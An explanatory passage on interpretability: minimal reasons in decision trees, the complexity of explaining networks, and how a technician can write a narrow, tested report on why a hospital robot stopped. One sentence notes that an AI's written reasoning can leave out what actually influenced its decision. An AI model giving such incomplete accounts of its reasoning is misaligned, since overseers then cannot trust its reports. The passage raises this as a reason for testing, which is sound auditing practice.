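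A technician with a decision tree can avoid the hard problem by accepting any minimal reason. They start with all the facts and remove one at a time, putting it back if the remaining facts no longer guarantee the decision. This requires only one easy check for each fact. In the example, removing the button first leaves the battery and the charger, while removing the battery first leaves only the button. Both answers are correct, but somebody who sees only one may not realise there is another.

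Unlike Rice's theorem, these results concern questions that a computer can always answer if it has enough time. They describe the worst case, so the questions may be much easier to answer for a particular network. They also measure how much work a computer must do, which Barceló and colleagues do not equate with how well a person understands the model. Later papers, including *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) and *Additive Models Explained* (2025), extend this work to groups of models that decide together and to models that add up separate contributions from their inputs.

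### What an investigator can sign off

The technician can sign a report on the hospital robot without understanding its whole network if the report answers a narrow question and describes the tests. Thompson and Layzell made a similarly limited claim about their tone circuit. They judged one kind of failure unlikely, although they did not know how the circuit measured a pulse. If the robot writes out its reasons, the technician should test those too, because written reasoning can omit what influenced a decision.

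For the robot with hot motors, the report might read:

> The robot stopped on all 12 occasions because its motor temperature reading was above 70°C. We replayed the recorded inputs with this reading lowered to 50°C, and the controller kept the robot going every time. Changing only the battery reading made no difference. We do not know which units in the network detect the high reading, or whether other conditions could also make the robot stop.

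The report refers to the temperature *reading* because replaying the inputs cannot show whether the motors were that hot. The technician would have to check them with a separate thermometer before deciding whether to repair the motors or the sensor. The findings apply only to the version of the controller that the technician tested, so somebody will have to repeat the tests if engineers retrain the network.
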